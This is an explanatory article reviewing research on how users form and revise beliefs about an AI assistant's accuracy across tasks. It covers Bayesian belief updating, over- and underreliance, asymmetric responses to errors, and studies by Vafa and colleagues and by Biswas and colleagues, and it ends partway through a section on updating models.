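# How people learn what an AI system can do: the weight of errors and the transfer of skill across tasks

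## What it means to trust an AI system the right amount

Users of an AI system usually judge what it can do from the few answers they have seen. Researchers in psychology, economics and human–computer interaction study how far a wrong answer lowers users' expectations, whether success on one kind of task raises their expectations for another, and how closely those expectations match the system's actual record. Users accept wrong answers when they expect too much and turn down good help when they expect too little.

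*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) begins with a student who has an AI assistant fix the grammar of an essay and then, without hesitation, lets it recommend an itinerary for a city she does not know. Suppose instead that she hesitates. She has checked the grammar corrections and found nothing wrong, and now she has to choose between giving the assistant her dates and budget and spending an evening planning the trip herself.

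### Attitude, expectation and action

The student's *trust* is her attitude that the assistant will do what she wants. Her *accuracy belief* is the probability she assigns to the assistant producing an itinerary that works. Her *reliance* is what she then does, either booking what the assistant proposes or planning the trip herself.

Reliance, accuracy belief and trust need to be measured separately. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people work through grammar, travel and picture questions with a simulated assistant. On every trial, participants chose between answering themselves and letting the AI answer (reliance). After seeing the result, they estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that the AI would get the next question right (accuracy belief), and rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5 (trust). One of those statements begins "I can rely on the system", which is a little confusing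 because agreeing with it expresses an attitude, not a choice to let the AI answer.

People often treat the three as one thing in ordinary speech, but any one of them can change while another stays the same. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students about AI and human explanations. One of them called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway, because at two in the morning there was nobody else to ask. The students also trusted their teaching assistants but avoided going to them for fear of looking incompetent. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, and the researchers had only the students' own account of their habits.

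Reliance also depends on users' confidence in their own ability. Biswas and colleagues found that, with belief in the AI's accuracy held constant, going from no self-confidence to complete self-confidence cut the odds of handing over the task to about a fifth. At equal self-confidence, going from no belief in the AI to complete belief raised those odds almost sevenfold. So if the student thinks her own itineraries work 90 times in 100, learning that the assistant's work 70 times rather than 60 raises her belief in its accuracy, but she still plans the trip herself.

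Trust can fall while the belief about accuracy stays the same. If the student learns that the assistant's maker sells users' travel plans to advertisers, she may like the assistant much less and still expect its train times to be correct. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that most later work builds on, bases trust on three kinds of information about a machine: how well it performs, how it works, and what its designers made it for. A belief about accuracy covers only performance. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust then shapes an intention, which leads to action if time and effort allow, so trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".

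Researchers do not always keep to these distinctions. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), for example, defines overtrust as excessive reliance and undertrust as insufficient reliance, using words for an attitude to name a behaviour. A reader who sees the claim that people "overtrust" AI should check whether the researchers measured attitudes or behaviour.

### Right on average, wrong on every task

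*Calibration* is how closely a user's beliefs about a system's accuracy match its actual success rate. A user can be well calibrated about the system as a whole without being well calibrated about each kind of task, and vice versa.

Suppose the assistant corrects essays properly 98% of the time and plans workable trips 62% of the time, and the student asks for the two equally often. Its overall success rate is 80%, and she believes that rate applies to whatever she asks. She is perfectly calibrated about the assistant as a whole, but her estimate is 18 points too low for essays and 18 points too high for trips.

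How much this hurts her depends on her own skill. If she would succeed 70% of the time at either job, she hands over both, because the assistant's overall success rate is 80%. This helps with essays but lowers her chance of success on trips from 70% to 62%. If she would succeed 90% of the time, she keeps both jobs, which is the right choice for trips but leaves her success rate on essays 8 points below the assistant's. Her overall calibration also depends on the mix of jobs. If she asks for three trips for every essay, the assistant's overall success rate falls to 71%, although the assistant hasn't changed.

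Lee and See had terms for this long before chatbots. Trust has high *functional specificity* when it follows the capabilities of particular functions, and low functional specificity when it follows those of the whole system. Trust has poor *resolution* when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. The student's trust has the poorest possible resolution because it is the same for two tasks on which the system's performance differs by 36 points.

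A questionnaire that asks once how much she trusts the assistant will not detect any of this. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that many studies still measure trust as a single global self-report, although calibration is a relation between trust and actual capability. Trust scores and success rates are also in different units. A belief of 80% can be compared with a success rate of 62%, but nobody knows what success rate a trust score of four out of five should match.

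### Why the rate of acceptance is not enough

*Overreliance* is using a system's output when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting it when it is right and would have helped. A student who already has a good plan isn't under-relying by turning down another good plan, because the student loses nothing. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) defines both terms by comparison with how well people would have done alone. They over-rely when they follow an AI that does worse than that, and under-rely when they pass up one that does better.

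Counting how often people accept what the AI offers doesn't measure either one. If the student sees 100 itineraries, 62 of them workable, and accepts 62, she may have accepted exactly the workable ones. Or she may have accepted all 38 bad ones along with 24 workable ones, and refused the other 38 workable ones. In both cases her acceptance rate equals the assistant's 62% success rate, so her trust looks perfectly adjusted.

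Agreement causes a further difficulty. If she had already settled on the morning train and the assistant proposes the morning train, her taking it shows nothing about reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore works from the user's first answer, the advice and the final answer together. With underreliance added, the cases look like this:

| User's first answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Result |
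|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Changes to the advice | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changes to the advice | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Underreliance |
| Same as the advice | Same as the user's answer | Unchanged | Reliance cannot be inferred |

Most researchers who measure appropriate reliance now collect answers in steps, as did 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. This makes the task somewhat artificial, since few people draft an itinerary before they ask for one. Records of real conversations avoid that problem, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they show what users type next and leave what users privately believe and later decide largely unobserved.

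Rates of underreliance and overreliance are hard to compare when they have different denominators. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams who answered questions together with AI systems, the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases in which they had first been correct. The paper concludes that underreliance was the bigger problem. But some of the difference between the two rates may come from their denominators. An opportunity for help exists only when the team is wrong and the AI is right, while the cases in which a team started out correct presumably include many where the AI was also correct and could not have misled anyone.

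Judging a user by one accepted error can be unfair. Accepting a bad essay correction from an assistant that is right 98 times in 100 counts as overreliance under the definition above, yet few people would call the decision foolish. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as either adopting a wrong output or delegating where delegation is undesirable. The first criterion concerns the outcome and the second concerns the decision, so a user can meet one without meeting the other. A single accepted error is therefore weak evidence about a user's judgment, and the rate of accepted errors is better evidence, especially when considered alongside the effort that checking would have taken.

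A student whose trust is perfectly calibrated can know that exactly 62% of the trips work and still not know which ones. Raees and Papangelis adopt a stricter standard for appropriate reliance, which requires users to tell correct advice from incorrect advice in each case and act accordingly.

### A belief as a count of successes and failures

A user's belief about the system's accuracy before she sees a result is the *prior*, and her belief afterwards is the *posterior*. Probability theory gives the rule for getting from one to the other. When answers are either right or wrong, the usual tool is the Beta-Bernoulli model, which represents the prior as if it came from a count of past successes and failures, most of them imagined. Each new result adds one to the count of successes or failures.

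Say that the student gives the assistant a 50% chance of planning a trip well. She might hold that belief loosely, as though she had seen one success and one failure, or more firmly, as though she had seen five of each. One good itinerary takes the loose belief to two successes out of three, or 67%. It takes the firmer belief to six out of eleven, or 55%. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, write the rule compactly:

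$$p(c,f)=\frac{S\,p_0+c}{S+c+f}$$

Here $p_0$ is the prior, $S$ is the size of the imagined count, and $c$ and $f$ are the numbers of successes and failures the user has since seen. A large $S$ makes a belief hard to shift. The order of the results doesn't matter because the formula uses only the totals. Many people are surprised that a belief above 50% should move further after an error than after a success.

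$S$ can't be observed directly, so Biswas and colleagues inferred it by asking participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were correct, and if it were incorrect. Someone who puts the AI's accuracy at 50%, and would raise that to 60% after a correct answer or lower it to 40% after an incorrect one, is reasoning as if she had already seen four answers, two correct and two incorrect.

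Temperament is one source of the imagined part of the count. In the same experiment, each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation was associated with a prior about 8 points higher at the start of a task. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that participants placed high trust in language models they had never used before.

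The model is a benchmark, and it assumes that the user finds out whether each answer was right. When participants in that last study received no such feedback, they showed no significant calibration to what the AI models could do. The student may learn that an itinerary was bad only when she arrives at a closed museum. The model also requires each answer to be either right or wrong, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that the output of language models is often partly correct or a matter of taste. A three-day itinerary with one bad connection, for example, is hard to count as either right or wrong.

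The belief people report can also differ from the one they hold. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas and colleagues reanalyzed the 7,200 trials of their earlier experiment and found that the reported number did not change after feedback in 67.3% of them. Those participants may have learned nothing from the result, or their belief may have shifted by a point or two and they did not bother to move the slider. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

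### From operators to chat users

These questions predate language models. They come from research on people who supervised automatic machinery and had to decide when to take over. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, had operators run a simulated pasteurization plant with controllers they could leave on automatic or work by hand. Introducing faults changed the operators' trust, and the effect of a fault spread over several trials. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's personal bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers.

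In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways the use of automation can go wrong. *Misuse* is overreliance, which leads people to stop monitoring properly. *Disuse* is neglect of automation that would have helped, and false alarms commonly cause it. In *abuse*, designers and managers automate a job without regard for what that does to the people left in it, so the operator is not always the one at fault. Lee and See give real examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

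Lee's plant was divided into three controllers, so an operator could form a view of each. A chat assistant built on a general-purpose language model takes essays, itineraries, tax questions and medical worries through the same text box and answers them all in the same fluent prose, and nothing on the screen shows where one competence ends and another begins. Ibrahim and colleagues warn of an "illusion of universal competence" that hides uneven performance across domains. Biswas and colleagues scripted a simulated assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on picture questions. Those rates are experimental settings, not measurements of any real model.

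So the user has to do the dividing. The student has to decide which count her clean essay belongs in. If she keeps one count for everything the assistant does, the essay raises her expectations for the trip as much as a good itinerary would. If she keeps a separate count for every task, the essay doesn't raise them at all, and she starts again from her prior each time she asks for something new. Participants in the study by Biswas and colleagues did something in between, as their expectations of the assistant on a new task depended partly on what they had come to believe about it on the previous one.

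## How people generalize from one answer to another

If a clean essay from an AI assistant makes a student more hopeful about the itinerary it hasn't written yet, she is generalizing from one answer to another. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected nearly 19,000 examples of people making, or not making, this kind of generalization.

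People decide what to use a language model for based on what they think it can do. A business owner who believes that a model summarizes meetings well but answers emails badly will use it only to summarize meetings. The model's usefulness to her then depends on her beliefs as well as its skill, and a benchmark score measures only the skill.

### The rule and the change it produces

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ a question someone is wondering about, and $x'$ a question she has seen the model answer. Her prior, $b(x \mid f)$, is the probability she gives to the model answering $x$ correctly. The *human generalization function*, $b(x \mid x', f)$, gives her belief about $x$ once she has seen $x'$ and the model's response to it. The belief change is the difference between the two:

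$$\Delta(x \mid x', f) = b(x \mid x', f) - b(x \mid f)$$

For the student, $x$ is the itinerary and $x'$ is the essay. If one count covers everything, $\Delta$ will be nonzero for almost any two questions, but if each task has its own count, $\Delta$ will be nonzero only when both questions come from the same task.

Under this definition, a change in belief isn't necessarily a mistake. Vafa and colleagues point out that the function could come from Bayes' rule if the person has a view of how success on one question relates to success on the other. Suppose the student imagines 100 assistants like hers. She thinks 80 would correct the essay properly, 60 would plan the trip well, and 54 would do both. If her assistant corrects the essay properly, her belief that it would plan the trip well should rise from 60% to 54 out of 80, or 67.5%. If it doesn't, her belief should fall to 6 out of 20, or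 30%. If she thought the two skills were unrelated, she would expect 48 assistants to do both, and her belief would stay at 60% after either result.

### One item in the survey

One example in the paper pairs a question about immunology with one about ice hockey. A respondent would first see a multiple-choice question about the special feature of adaptive immunity and estimate how likely a large language model is to answer it correctly, say 70%. She would then see how the model responded when asked whether "Aleksander Barkov passed the puck" is a plausible sentence, and could revise her estimate. If the model got the hockey question right, $\Delta$ is zero if she stays at 70% and 0.05 if she goes to 75%.

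The survey didn't name a model, so respondents had to imagine one. Someone who used a chatbot every day may have imagined a different system from someone who had only read about chatbots.

The questions came from two standard tests of language models, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Vafa and colleagues used all 57 subjects in MMLU, which include mathematics, literature, law and business. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of tasks chosen to be difficult for language models, such as tracking football players as they swap positions. The researchers used 22 of its tasks and left out six that they thought people would struggle to understand. They also dropped questions longer than 750 characters, which left 16,347 questions from 79 tasks.

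The respondents were English speakers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each had to pass two comprehension checks and then judged 15 pairs for $2.50. The median respondent finished in 12 minutes, or at most 48 seconds a pair, which isn't long for reading two exam questions and making two probability estimates.

### Most answers changed nobody's mind

In a pilot, the researchers drew pairs of questions at random. For most pairs, seeing the model's answer did not change the number respondents gave.

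This result is not very surprising. If the 79 tasks were equal in size, only one random pair in 79 would come from a single task, and the rest would resemble the hockey and immunity questions. Few people would expect a model's knowledge of hockey to predict much about its knowledge of antibodies. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people treat every answer as a sign of one general level of ability. After seeing a single answer, most people seem to judge most subjects separately.

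It is harder to say how strictly people separate one task from another, because they can report the same number even after their belief has changed. Most reports in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues also stayed the same, even though the feedback and the next question belonged to the same task. Some people in the survey may therefore have changed their beliefs slightly without changing their answers.

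The 16,347 questions form about 267 million ordered pairs. Most pairs would have shown no change in people's beliefs, so choosing them at random would have wasted most of the money spent on the survey. Vafa and colleagues therefore ran the survey in seven stages and used the results of each stage to choose pairs for the next. After every stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs. They then drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its predictions and the rest from elsewhere, in case BERT had missed some. Statisticians call this kind of method a bandit, because it balances choosing options that have worked well so far with trying less-tested ones, as a gambler does with slot machines. BERT got better at finding pairs that changed people's beliefs as the survey went on.

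The seven stages produced 18,480 responses. An eighth stage supplied a test set of 492 pairs. At least eight people judged each pair, and the majority decided whether it counted as changing beliefs. The published total of 18,972 examples counts each test pair once, so the number of individual judgments was at least 22,416.

In the test set, 43% of the pairs changed beliefs, but this figure does not estimate how often an answer changes a user's mind, because the researchers used BERT's predictions to select the pairs. They drew two-thirds from the 1% that BERT rated most likely to change beliefs and one-third from the 1% it rated least likely. Even if every change occurred in the first group, only about 65% of the pairs in that group would have changed the beliefs of a majority of respondents.

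### Wrong answers changed beliefs more often

In the survey, people revised their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. To estimate the difference, Vafa and colleagues drew 10,000 new pairs at random and had BERT predict the chance of a belief change for each pair twice, once as if the model had answered $x'$ correctly and once as if it had answered wrongly. The average prediction was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one.

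These are predictions about pairs that no respondent judged, though Vafa and colleagues say that the difference mirrors a pattern in the survey responses. In the raw data, the questions that models get wrong may differ from the ones they get right, and the sampling scheme chose pairs that were likely to change people's beliefs. Predicting responses to the same 10,000 pairs, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, removes those differences, but any bias BERT learned from its training data affects both averages.

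The two figures measure how often beliefs change, but not how far or in which direction. A respondent who goes from 70% to 69% counts the same as one who goes from 70% to 10%. Someone who became more confident after an error would also count as a change, so 0.46 is not quite the chance that an error lowers a user's confidence in a model.

A gap in frequency is slightly strange. Someone who followed Bayes' rule exactly and reported every shift would change her belief on the same pairs whether the answer was right or wrong, because she either thinks the two skills are related or she doesn't. Rounding could produce the gap. Suppose the student thinks that 50 of her 100 imagined assistants would manage both jobs, instead of the 54 she assumed earlier. A good essay should now raise her belief about the trip from 60% to 62.5%, and a bad one should lower it to 50%. If she answers in steps of ten,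 she reports 60% after the good essay and 50% after the bad one. Her reports change only after errors, although both results affected what she thinks. Or people may notice errors and pay little attention to successes. The averages of 0.46 and 0.32 fit either explanation.

Biswas and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. Their participants changed their reported beliefs less often after the AI was right than after it was wrong, with odds 12% lower even after adjusting for how far each result was from what the participant had expected. The researchers suggest that people may be more sensitive to failures, but that the difference may also arise because a belief near 100% has little room to rise and because people report in coarse steps. The study supports the survey's finding but doesn't replicate it, because its participants received repeated feedback and judged the next question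 in the same task.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Vafa and colleagues also examined the pairs for which BERT made its most extreme predictions. Most of these predictions make intuitive sense. For example, BERT predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry was very likely to change beliefs about a question on metabolism, and that a right answer about a television sitcom was very unlikely to change beliefs about basic arithmetic.

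One example paired a basic question about colour with a complex one about chemistry. BERT predicts that people will probably not change their expectations about the chemistry question if the model gets the colour question right, but are more likely to change them if it gets the colour question wrong. The researchers interpret this to mean that success on an easy question gives people little information about a harder one, while failure on an easy question makes success on the harder one seem unlikely. One respondent who explained their answer wrote, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question."

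This reading is plausible, since a person who assumes that what is hard for people is hard for a machine would reason this way. But the evidence for it is thin. Vafa and colleagues picked an example from the extremes of a model's predictions. They did not rate the questions for difficulty or count how many easy-to-hard pairs followed the pattern, and they stress that such interpretations "do not hold universally".

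MIT's news release about the research, *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), makes the much firmer claim that people "tended to believe" a model's performance on simple questions would have little bearing on its performance on complex ones. This turns a prediction about one pair of questions into a tendency among survey participants. It also omits half of the pattern, because a bad answer to the colour question has plenty of bearing on how people expect the model to do on the chemistry question.

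Outside research gives some support to the claim about errors. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Papenmeier and colleagues that people judged a predictive model less accurate when it failed on tasks described as easy than when it failed on tasks described as difficult or impossible. But participants judged the model's overall accuracy, so the finding doesn't show how failure on an easy task affects expectations about a particular harder question.

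People can give a lot of weight to a success on a hard question when they predict whether a model will answer an easier one correctly. In one pair of questions from the survey, respondents who saw a correct answer to an economics problem about income and saving became more confident that the model would get a sum of single-digit numbers right. This seems reasonable, since a person who can do the economics can normally do the sum. But Llama-2 70B, a language model Meta released in 2023, got the economics problem right and the sum wrong.

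### How predictable the changes were

If people generalized at random, no one could predict which pairs would change their beliefs. Vafa and colleagues trained or prompted several models to make that prediction and scored them on the 492 test pairs by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen pair that changed beliefs above a randomly chosen pair that didn't. Guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

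| Prediction method | All pairs | After a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the observed answer was right | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus whether both questions share a task | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Numerical summaries of both questions | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| BERT, trained on the survey | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Llama-2 13B, trained on the survey | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
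| GPT-4, shown ten examples | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The simplest baseline uses only whether the observed answer was right and scores 0.60. BERT also uses the text of the two questions and scores 0.81. So respondents generalized in consistent ways, and the wording of the questions is much more informative about when they generalize than whether the observed answer was right.

The score of 0.81 probably overstates BERT's ability. The test pairs came from the top and bottom 1% of a ranking by an earlier round of BERT, and extremes are easier to tell apart than the 98% in between. AUC also measures only ranking, so a method could put every pair in the right order and still set every probability ten points too high. This is a reason not to rely on the exact values of 0.46 and 0.32. By the paper's other measure, which penalizes misplaced confidence, BERT gave the outcome that occurred a probability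 of about 55% on (geometric) average, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Vafa and colleagues take the low scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a sign that larger language models may lose some of the information needed to predict how people generalize, although they allow that better prompts might help. The comparison is uneven, because they trained BERT and Llama-2 on all 18,480 responses but gave the GPT models ten examples in a prompt. Of the two sizes of Llama-2 they trained, the larger did better.

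The second row of the table is more relevant to the student's problem. Knowing whether the two questions share a task helps a lot in predicting a belief change after a right answer, but barely helps after a wrong one. Once the result is fixed, the method uses only one yes-or-no fact, so its scores can be converted into shares. After right answers, same-task pairs were 36 percentage points more common among pairs where beliefs changed than among pairs where they didn't, compared with only 11 points after wrong answers.

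If that holds generally, a success mostly affects what people expect on the same task, while an error can lower, or at least change, what they expect on very different tasks. A good essay would then do little to raise the student's confidence in the itinerary, but a bad one might lower it a lot. Vafa and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, which rests on a few hundred pairs that BERT selected, with no margin of error. It would be worth testing on randomly drawn pairs.

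### Judging people and judging models

People learn to generalize by dealing with other people. If a friend is fussy about grammar, people expect her to write good sentences, and usually she does. Vafa and colleagues tested in a small additional study whether this kind of inference works better when it is about people than when it is about language models.

The researchers used only two tasks, high-school chemistry and logic puzzles about the order of three objects. Fifteen people supplied 300 answers, and language models answered questions from the same tasks. Respondents then stated a prior belief, saw one answer and revised that belief. The researchers told them that some answers came from AI systems and others from humans, but not which were which.

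Across 585 pairs, the revised beliefs matched the humans' answers better than the models' answers. The humans failed more often than the models when respondents thought success unlikely (below 30%), and succeeded more often when respondents thought it likely (above 70%). A difference in overall ability can't explain this, because a weaker group would fail more often in both cases. The humans' success rate rose with the respondents' confidence, but the relationship was less clear for the models.

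Respondents didn't know whose answers they were seeing, so they had to apply the same rule to people and models, and it worked better for people. The most likely reason is that one right answer from a person is a better guide to that person's next answer than one right answer from a model is to the model's. Rambachan gives this explanation in the news release, saying that language models "don't actually show patterns of expertise like people would".

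MIT presents the comparison as a main result of the survey. It reports that participants "did quite well" with humans and were "much worse" with language models, but doesn't mention the two tasks or the hidden sources. It also suggests that people may do worse with models because they have had less experience with them. That could be true in everyday use. In this study, however, respondents could have used such experience only if they guessed from the answer that a machine had written it. The study therefore can't show how well people judge a language model when they know they are judging one. Vafa and colleagues limit their conclusion to "this set of questions, LLMs, and survey-takers".

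### One answer, pooled respondents, 2024

Respondents in the main survey saw a single answer before revising their belief. A real user sees dozens, and early answers may affect her differently from later ones. In Biswas and colleagues' data, 36% to 37% of reports changed after each of the first three results in a task, and about 29% to 33% changed after later results. Vafa and colleagues suggest that, given certain assumptions, Bayes' rule could turn their one-answer results into predictions for several answers, but they haven't tested whether people combine answers that way.

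They also pooled all their respondents, so an average chance of 0.32 could mean that everyone changes their mind on about a third of pairs, or that a third of people change it every time and the rest never do. These would be very different groups of users to design for. The real pattern is probably a mixture, since Biswas and colleagues found that people whose reports didn't change in one task were more likely to show no change in another, though many of them did change their reports in other tasks.

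The respondents didn't choose the questions. Exam questions with one correct answer are easy to score, but people seldom ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions, such as which of four options is a feature of adaptive immunity. A user who chooses her own questions will tend to ask about related things, so she may meet far more question pairs that change her beliefs than she would in a random draw.

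The survey recorded what people believed about language models in 2024 or earlier. Vafa and colleagues expect the generalization function to change as people get to know the models better, and they recommend repeating the survey over time to track it. They also used BERT's predictions to score eight language models on how well each one matched users' expectations, so those scores would become outdated as the beliefs change. They have published the data, but it is unclear whether anyone has put the same questions to new respondents since 2024.

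## How much an error should change a belief, and how much it does

The claim that errors weigh more than successes can mean three things: errors change beliefs more often, they change beliefs by more, or they change beliefs by more than they should. Vafa and colleagues found the first in their survey. A person shows *asymmetric updating* if errors change her beliefs more often or by more than successes do. This is a bias only if she gives errors more weight than the evidence supports, so anyone who claims that users have this bias needs a benchmark for how much a belief should change.

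The claim that users overweight visible failures relative to successes is older than language models. Biswas and colleagues cite it from a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, *The role of trust in automation reliance*. A steep fall in trust after a failure isn't enough to establish this bias, because such a fall is often correct.

### When one error should outweigh four successes

Suppose the student's belief about the assistant's itineraries is equivalent to having seen eight good ones and two bad ones, so she expects 80% to be good. If she follows the Beta-Bernoulli rule exactly, another good itinerary raises her estimate to nine out of eleven, or 81.8%, while a bad one lowers it to eight out of eleven, or 72.7%. The error moves her estimate by 7.3 points, four times as much as the 1.8 points from the success.

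If $p$ is her belief and $S$ is the number of answers it is worth, the two steps are:

$$\text{rise}=\frac{1-p}{S+1},\qquad \text{fall}=\frac{p}{S+1},\qquad \frac{\text{fall}}{\text{rise}}=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The ratio is just the odds she gives to success, and it is the same for firm and loose beliefs because $S$ cancels out. For beliefs worth ten answers, the steps look like this:

| Belief before | After a success | After an error | Fall divided by rise |
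|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 36.4% | 27.3% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 54.5% | 45.5% | 1 |
| 80% | 81.8% | 72.7% | 4 |
| 90% | 90.9% | 81.8% | 9 |
| 98% | 98.2% | 89.1% | 49 |

At 50%, an error and a success move the belief equally far, and below 50% a success moves it further. The student's assistant corrects essays properly 98% of the time, and at that rate one error should move her belief as far as 49 successes.

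If the assistant plans 80 trips in 100 well, the student sees four successes for every error, and the four small increases in her belief offset the one large drop. If errors and successes changed her belief by the same amount, it would climb well above the true success rate.

When people expect a system to work, their trust in it should fall more after an error than it rises after a success. If they round their reports of trust, this difference can also make an error more likely than a success to change what they report.

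Under this rule, the more a result differs from what the user expected, the more it changes their belief. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an online experiment where people tried to spot deepfakes with advice from an AI. Computational modelling suggested that participants' trust affected how willing they were to agree with the AI, and that this trust depended on how capable they expected it to be. Performance did not differ between participants who got the advice during the decision and those who got it after a first judgment.

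The benchmark is limited because it treats all errors as alike and assumes that the system's success rate stays the same. If the student suspects that the company has just replaced the model, her older results are weaker evidence, and she would be right to lower her estimate below 72.7% after a bad itinerary. An error that the assistant makes while claiming to be certain is also evidence about how reliable its claims of certainty are, which a count of right and wrong answers leaves out.

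### Half the Bayesian step

Biswas and colleagues ran an experiment of 7,200 trials that had a benchmark of this kind. Participants answered ten questions in each task and saw the correct answer after each one.

To work out how far each person's belief should move, the researchers used the two hypothetical beliefs that she reported before each task, one for a correct next answer and one for an incorrect one. Suppose someone starts at 60%, and says that she would go to 64% after a correct answer and 54% after an incorrect one. The gap between the two hypothetical beliefs is always $1/(S+1)$, so a gap of 10 points means that her belief is worth nine answers. The benchmark step after result number $t$ is then:

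$$\Delta b_t=\frac{y_t-m_{t-1}}{S+t}$$

Here $y_t$ is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and $m_{t-1}$ is the benchmark belief just before the result. The steps shrink as results accumulate.

Participants showed *conservative updating*. They moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the benchmark, with a slope of 0.52 (a slope of 1 would match the benchmark). The person in the example would go from 60% to about 57% after a first error, although her own hypothetical answer was 54%.

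The standard came from the participants' own answers to hypothetical questions. On average, people changed their beliefs about half as much as they had expected to. This doesn't establish how much they should have changed them, for example whether a person who puts the AI at 60% should go to 54% after an error. They may have learned slowly, or they may have exaggerated in their hypothetical answers. Careless answers would also make the benchmark noisy, which pulls the slope towards zero.

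The hypothetical answers were often unusable. The slope of 0.52 comes from 3,430 belief changes, fewer than half of the total, because the strictest quality checks excluded the rest. A participant could fail these checks by saying, for instance, that a correct answer would lower her opinion of the AI. With looser checks the slope was 0.47. Where the researchers had no usable hypothetical answers, they also tried assuming that beliefs were worth 5, 10 or 20 answers, and got slopes between 0.47 and 0.49. These similar slopes are only partly reassuring, because the assumption of 10 answers applied to only 216 of the 656 blocks of ten trials.

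People were still wrong after ten questions partly because they updated slowly, and partly because they started with wrong beliefs that they held fairly firmly. Suppose someone starts the grammar task at 70%, with a belief worth nine answers, and then sees the AI get three out of ten right. Full Bayesian updating would take her to 49%, but at about half speed she ends at 59%. That is 29 points above the 30% the AI scored, and 19 of those points would remain even if she had followed the Bayesian benchmark exactly.

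The slope of 0.52 also doesn't show whether errors weighed too much, because it covers errors and successes together. The benchmark can't represent everyone who overweights errors, because it has two free numbers and each participant gave three estimates. For example, someone at 80% who says she would go to 82% after a success and 50% after an error doesn't fit any value of $S$, because her rise implies a belief worth nine answers and her fall implies one worth less than two.

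### Reports that stayed where they were

In the reanalysis that Biswas and colleagues published in August 2026, 67.3% of reports didn't change at all and another 9.1% moved by less than five points. The slope of 0.52, an average of half a step, can therefore come from many reports that didn't change and some that changed a lot.

The overall slope in the reanalysis was 0.494. It rose to 0.682 when the researchers left out the blocks that a flat line described best, and to 0.949 when they kept only the reports that had moved (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.08, which includes the full Bayesian step). These figures suggest but do not establish that people either ignore a result or learn from it almost perfectly.

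The data don't support that conclusion, because the researchers selected trials based on the outcome they were measuring. Suppose the benchmark always requires two users to move ten points. One ignores half the results and moves ten points after each of the others. The other always shifts her private belief by five points but reports only in multiples of ten, so her report doesn't change half the time and moves by ten the other half. Both have an overall slope of 0.5 and a slope of 1 among the reports that moved, yet the second user updates conservatively every time. Biswas and colleagues therefore treat 0.949 as a description of the reports that moved, not as an estimate of how people learn.

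Surprise best predicted which reports moved. The odds that a report moved were almost four times as high when a result completely contradicted the participant's belief as when it completely matched it. This probably helps explain why the overall slope is as high as 0.494. If a third of the reports had moved at random, at nearly the full rate, the slope would have been only about 0.32.

Some participants never changed a report in all 30 trials. The results they saw were about as surprising as everyone else's, with an average gap between belief and result of 44.3 points, against 44.6 for the others. Their beliefs were also about as inaccurate at the start of a task, at 29.5 points from the AI's actual accuracy, against 30.5 for the others. By the end, the others' beliefs were 21.1 points away, while theirs were as far off as before. Neither AI literacy nor general trust in automation predicted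 which blocks of trials had no changes in reports.

### Did errors move people more?

In the reanalysis, the odds that a report would move were 12% lower after a success than after an equally surprising error. That is a small difference. If 35% of reports move after an error, about 32% move after a success.

In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, the odds were 45% lower after a success, but that comparison did not account for surprise. Rounding could explain part of either gap, so neither establishes a bias.

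All of this concerns how often reports moved. To find out whether errors also moved them too far, it helps to look at the 13 models that Biswas and colleagues fitted to each participant's reports in each task. One of them, the good/bad-news model, has separate learning rates for results that are better and worse than expected:

$$b_t=b_{t-1}+\alpha_t\,(y_t-b_{t-1}),\qquad \alpha_t=\begin{cases}\alpha_{\text{good}} & \text{after good news}\\ \alpha_{\text{bad}} & \text{after bad news}\end{cases}$$

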